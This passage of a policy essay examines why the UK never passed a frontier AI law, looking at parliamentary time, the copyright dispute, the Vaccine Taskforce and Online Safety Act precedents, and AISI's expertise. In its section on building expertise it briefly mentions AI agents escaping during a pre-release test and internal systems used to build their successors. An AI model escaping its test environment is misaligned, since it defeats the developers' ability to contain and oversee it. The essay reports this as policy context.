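### Elections, reshuffles and copyright

Sunak did run short of time. His last session of Parliament lasted less than seven months, and only a very small bill could have passed. Labour also lost time to a change of technology secretary in 2025, a change of prime minister in 2026 and the quarrel over copyright.

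But Starmer's first session lasted well over a year and began with about 40 bills. Kyle originally wanted his bill to do only two things, so it could have been one of the shorter ones. Ministers found time for measures they cared about more, and governments often cite a lack of time when a bill is a low priority.

Kyle had cited copyright in 2025 as a reason to wait for a bigger bill, but Breese reports that Narayan used it at Labour's 2026 conference to argue against having a bill at all. Narayan claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country also lacked the energy and data centres for superintelligence, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

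Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, as saying Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material, and one that copies without permission usually risks a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. Narayan also overlooks the purpose of a testing law, which would apply mostly to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. Copyright gives little control over those models. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of an image generator after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

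### Two British precedents

The Vaccine Taskforce shows how fast a British government can move without passing a new Act. Ministers announced it in April 2020, and a nurse gave the first approved dose on 8 December. People usually credit the money, the outside leadership and the direct line to the prime minister, and Sunak copied the last two. But the vaccine programme also relied on existing medicines law. No company could sell a vaccine in Britain without approval, and regulations from 2012 let ministers authorise one temporarily in an emergency. Drug companies therefore had to show their data to a regulator, whatever their relationship with the Taskforce. AISI was also a new unit set up quickly, but it had no equivalent AI law to support it.

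The Online Safety Act, which requires websites and social networks to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material, took six years to get from green paper to law. The government published the green paper in October 2017, a white paper in 2019 and a draft bill in 2021, and introduced the bill itself in 2022. The process spanned a general election and four prime ministers. The bill became law on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak gave his Royal Society speech against rushing to regulate AI.

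Changes of leader and a crowded calendar delayed the Online Safety Act but did not stop it. One department was responsible for it for most of those six years. Children's charities and bereaved parents could name children who had died, which made it embarrassing for ministers to give up. Supporters of a frontier AI law could not name victims, because the catastrophe they feared had not happened.

The Act also weakens Reynolds's argument about jurisdiction. It applies to foreign companies with users in Britain, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. The large American social networks stayed. However, Parliament passed it before Trump returned to office, and an AI company might delay a new model in Britain more readily than a social network would abandon millions of existing users.

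When the online safety bill ran into trouble, Sunak's government removed its most disputed part, a duty concerning content that was legal but harmful to adults, in late 2022, and the rest passed. Kyle responded to trouble with the AI bill by widening it to cover copyright.

The comparison with online safety supports the explanation that worries about growth, investment and Trump stopped the frontier AI bill more easily because few people were ready to punish ministers for dropping it. Technology companies also lobbied hard over online safety, but a government department and an organised public pushed back for years.

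### The case for building expertise first

The best defence of the British record is that the government might not have been able to write a good law without AISI. In early 2023 DSIT had one frontier AI researcher and could not have judged whether a company's tests were any good, let alone written the rules for them. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told TIME that only governments could legitimately make decisions about these risks. A government can't make those decisions well if all its information comes from the companies.

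Other countries seem to have found the idea useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten that have set up similar bodies, often with British help. They also note that AISI recruited top researchers despite paying less than private companies, which a new regulator with a statute but no reputation might have struggled to do.

An early law might also have aimed at the wrong target. In 2023 nearly everybody discussed testing models before their public release, so a law written that winter would probably have focused on release. Since then, some of the most worrying incidents have happened before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test, and AISI now warns about systems that companies use internally to build their successors. The EU had a similar problem. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them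 after ChatGPT appeared.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts part of this argument, saying that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep up with the technology. But Parliament can make a statute flexible by fixing a duty in the Act and leaving technical thresholds to regulations. The EU did this with its threshold for the computing power used in training, which the Commission can change without a new law.

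The defence is therefore a good argument for building AISI before passing a law, but it gets weaker every year that AISI exists. It is also much stronger for some rules than for others. Ministers needed specialists to decide which results should stop a release, but far less technical knowledge to require companies to report serious incidents or to protect employees who disclose a danger. Neither rule would have depended on how models worked in 2023, and Parliament could have passed both without waiting for AISI's research.
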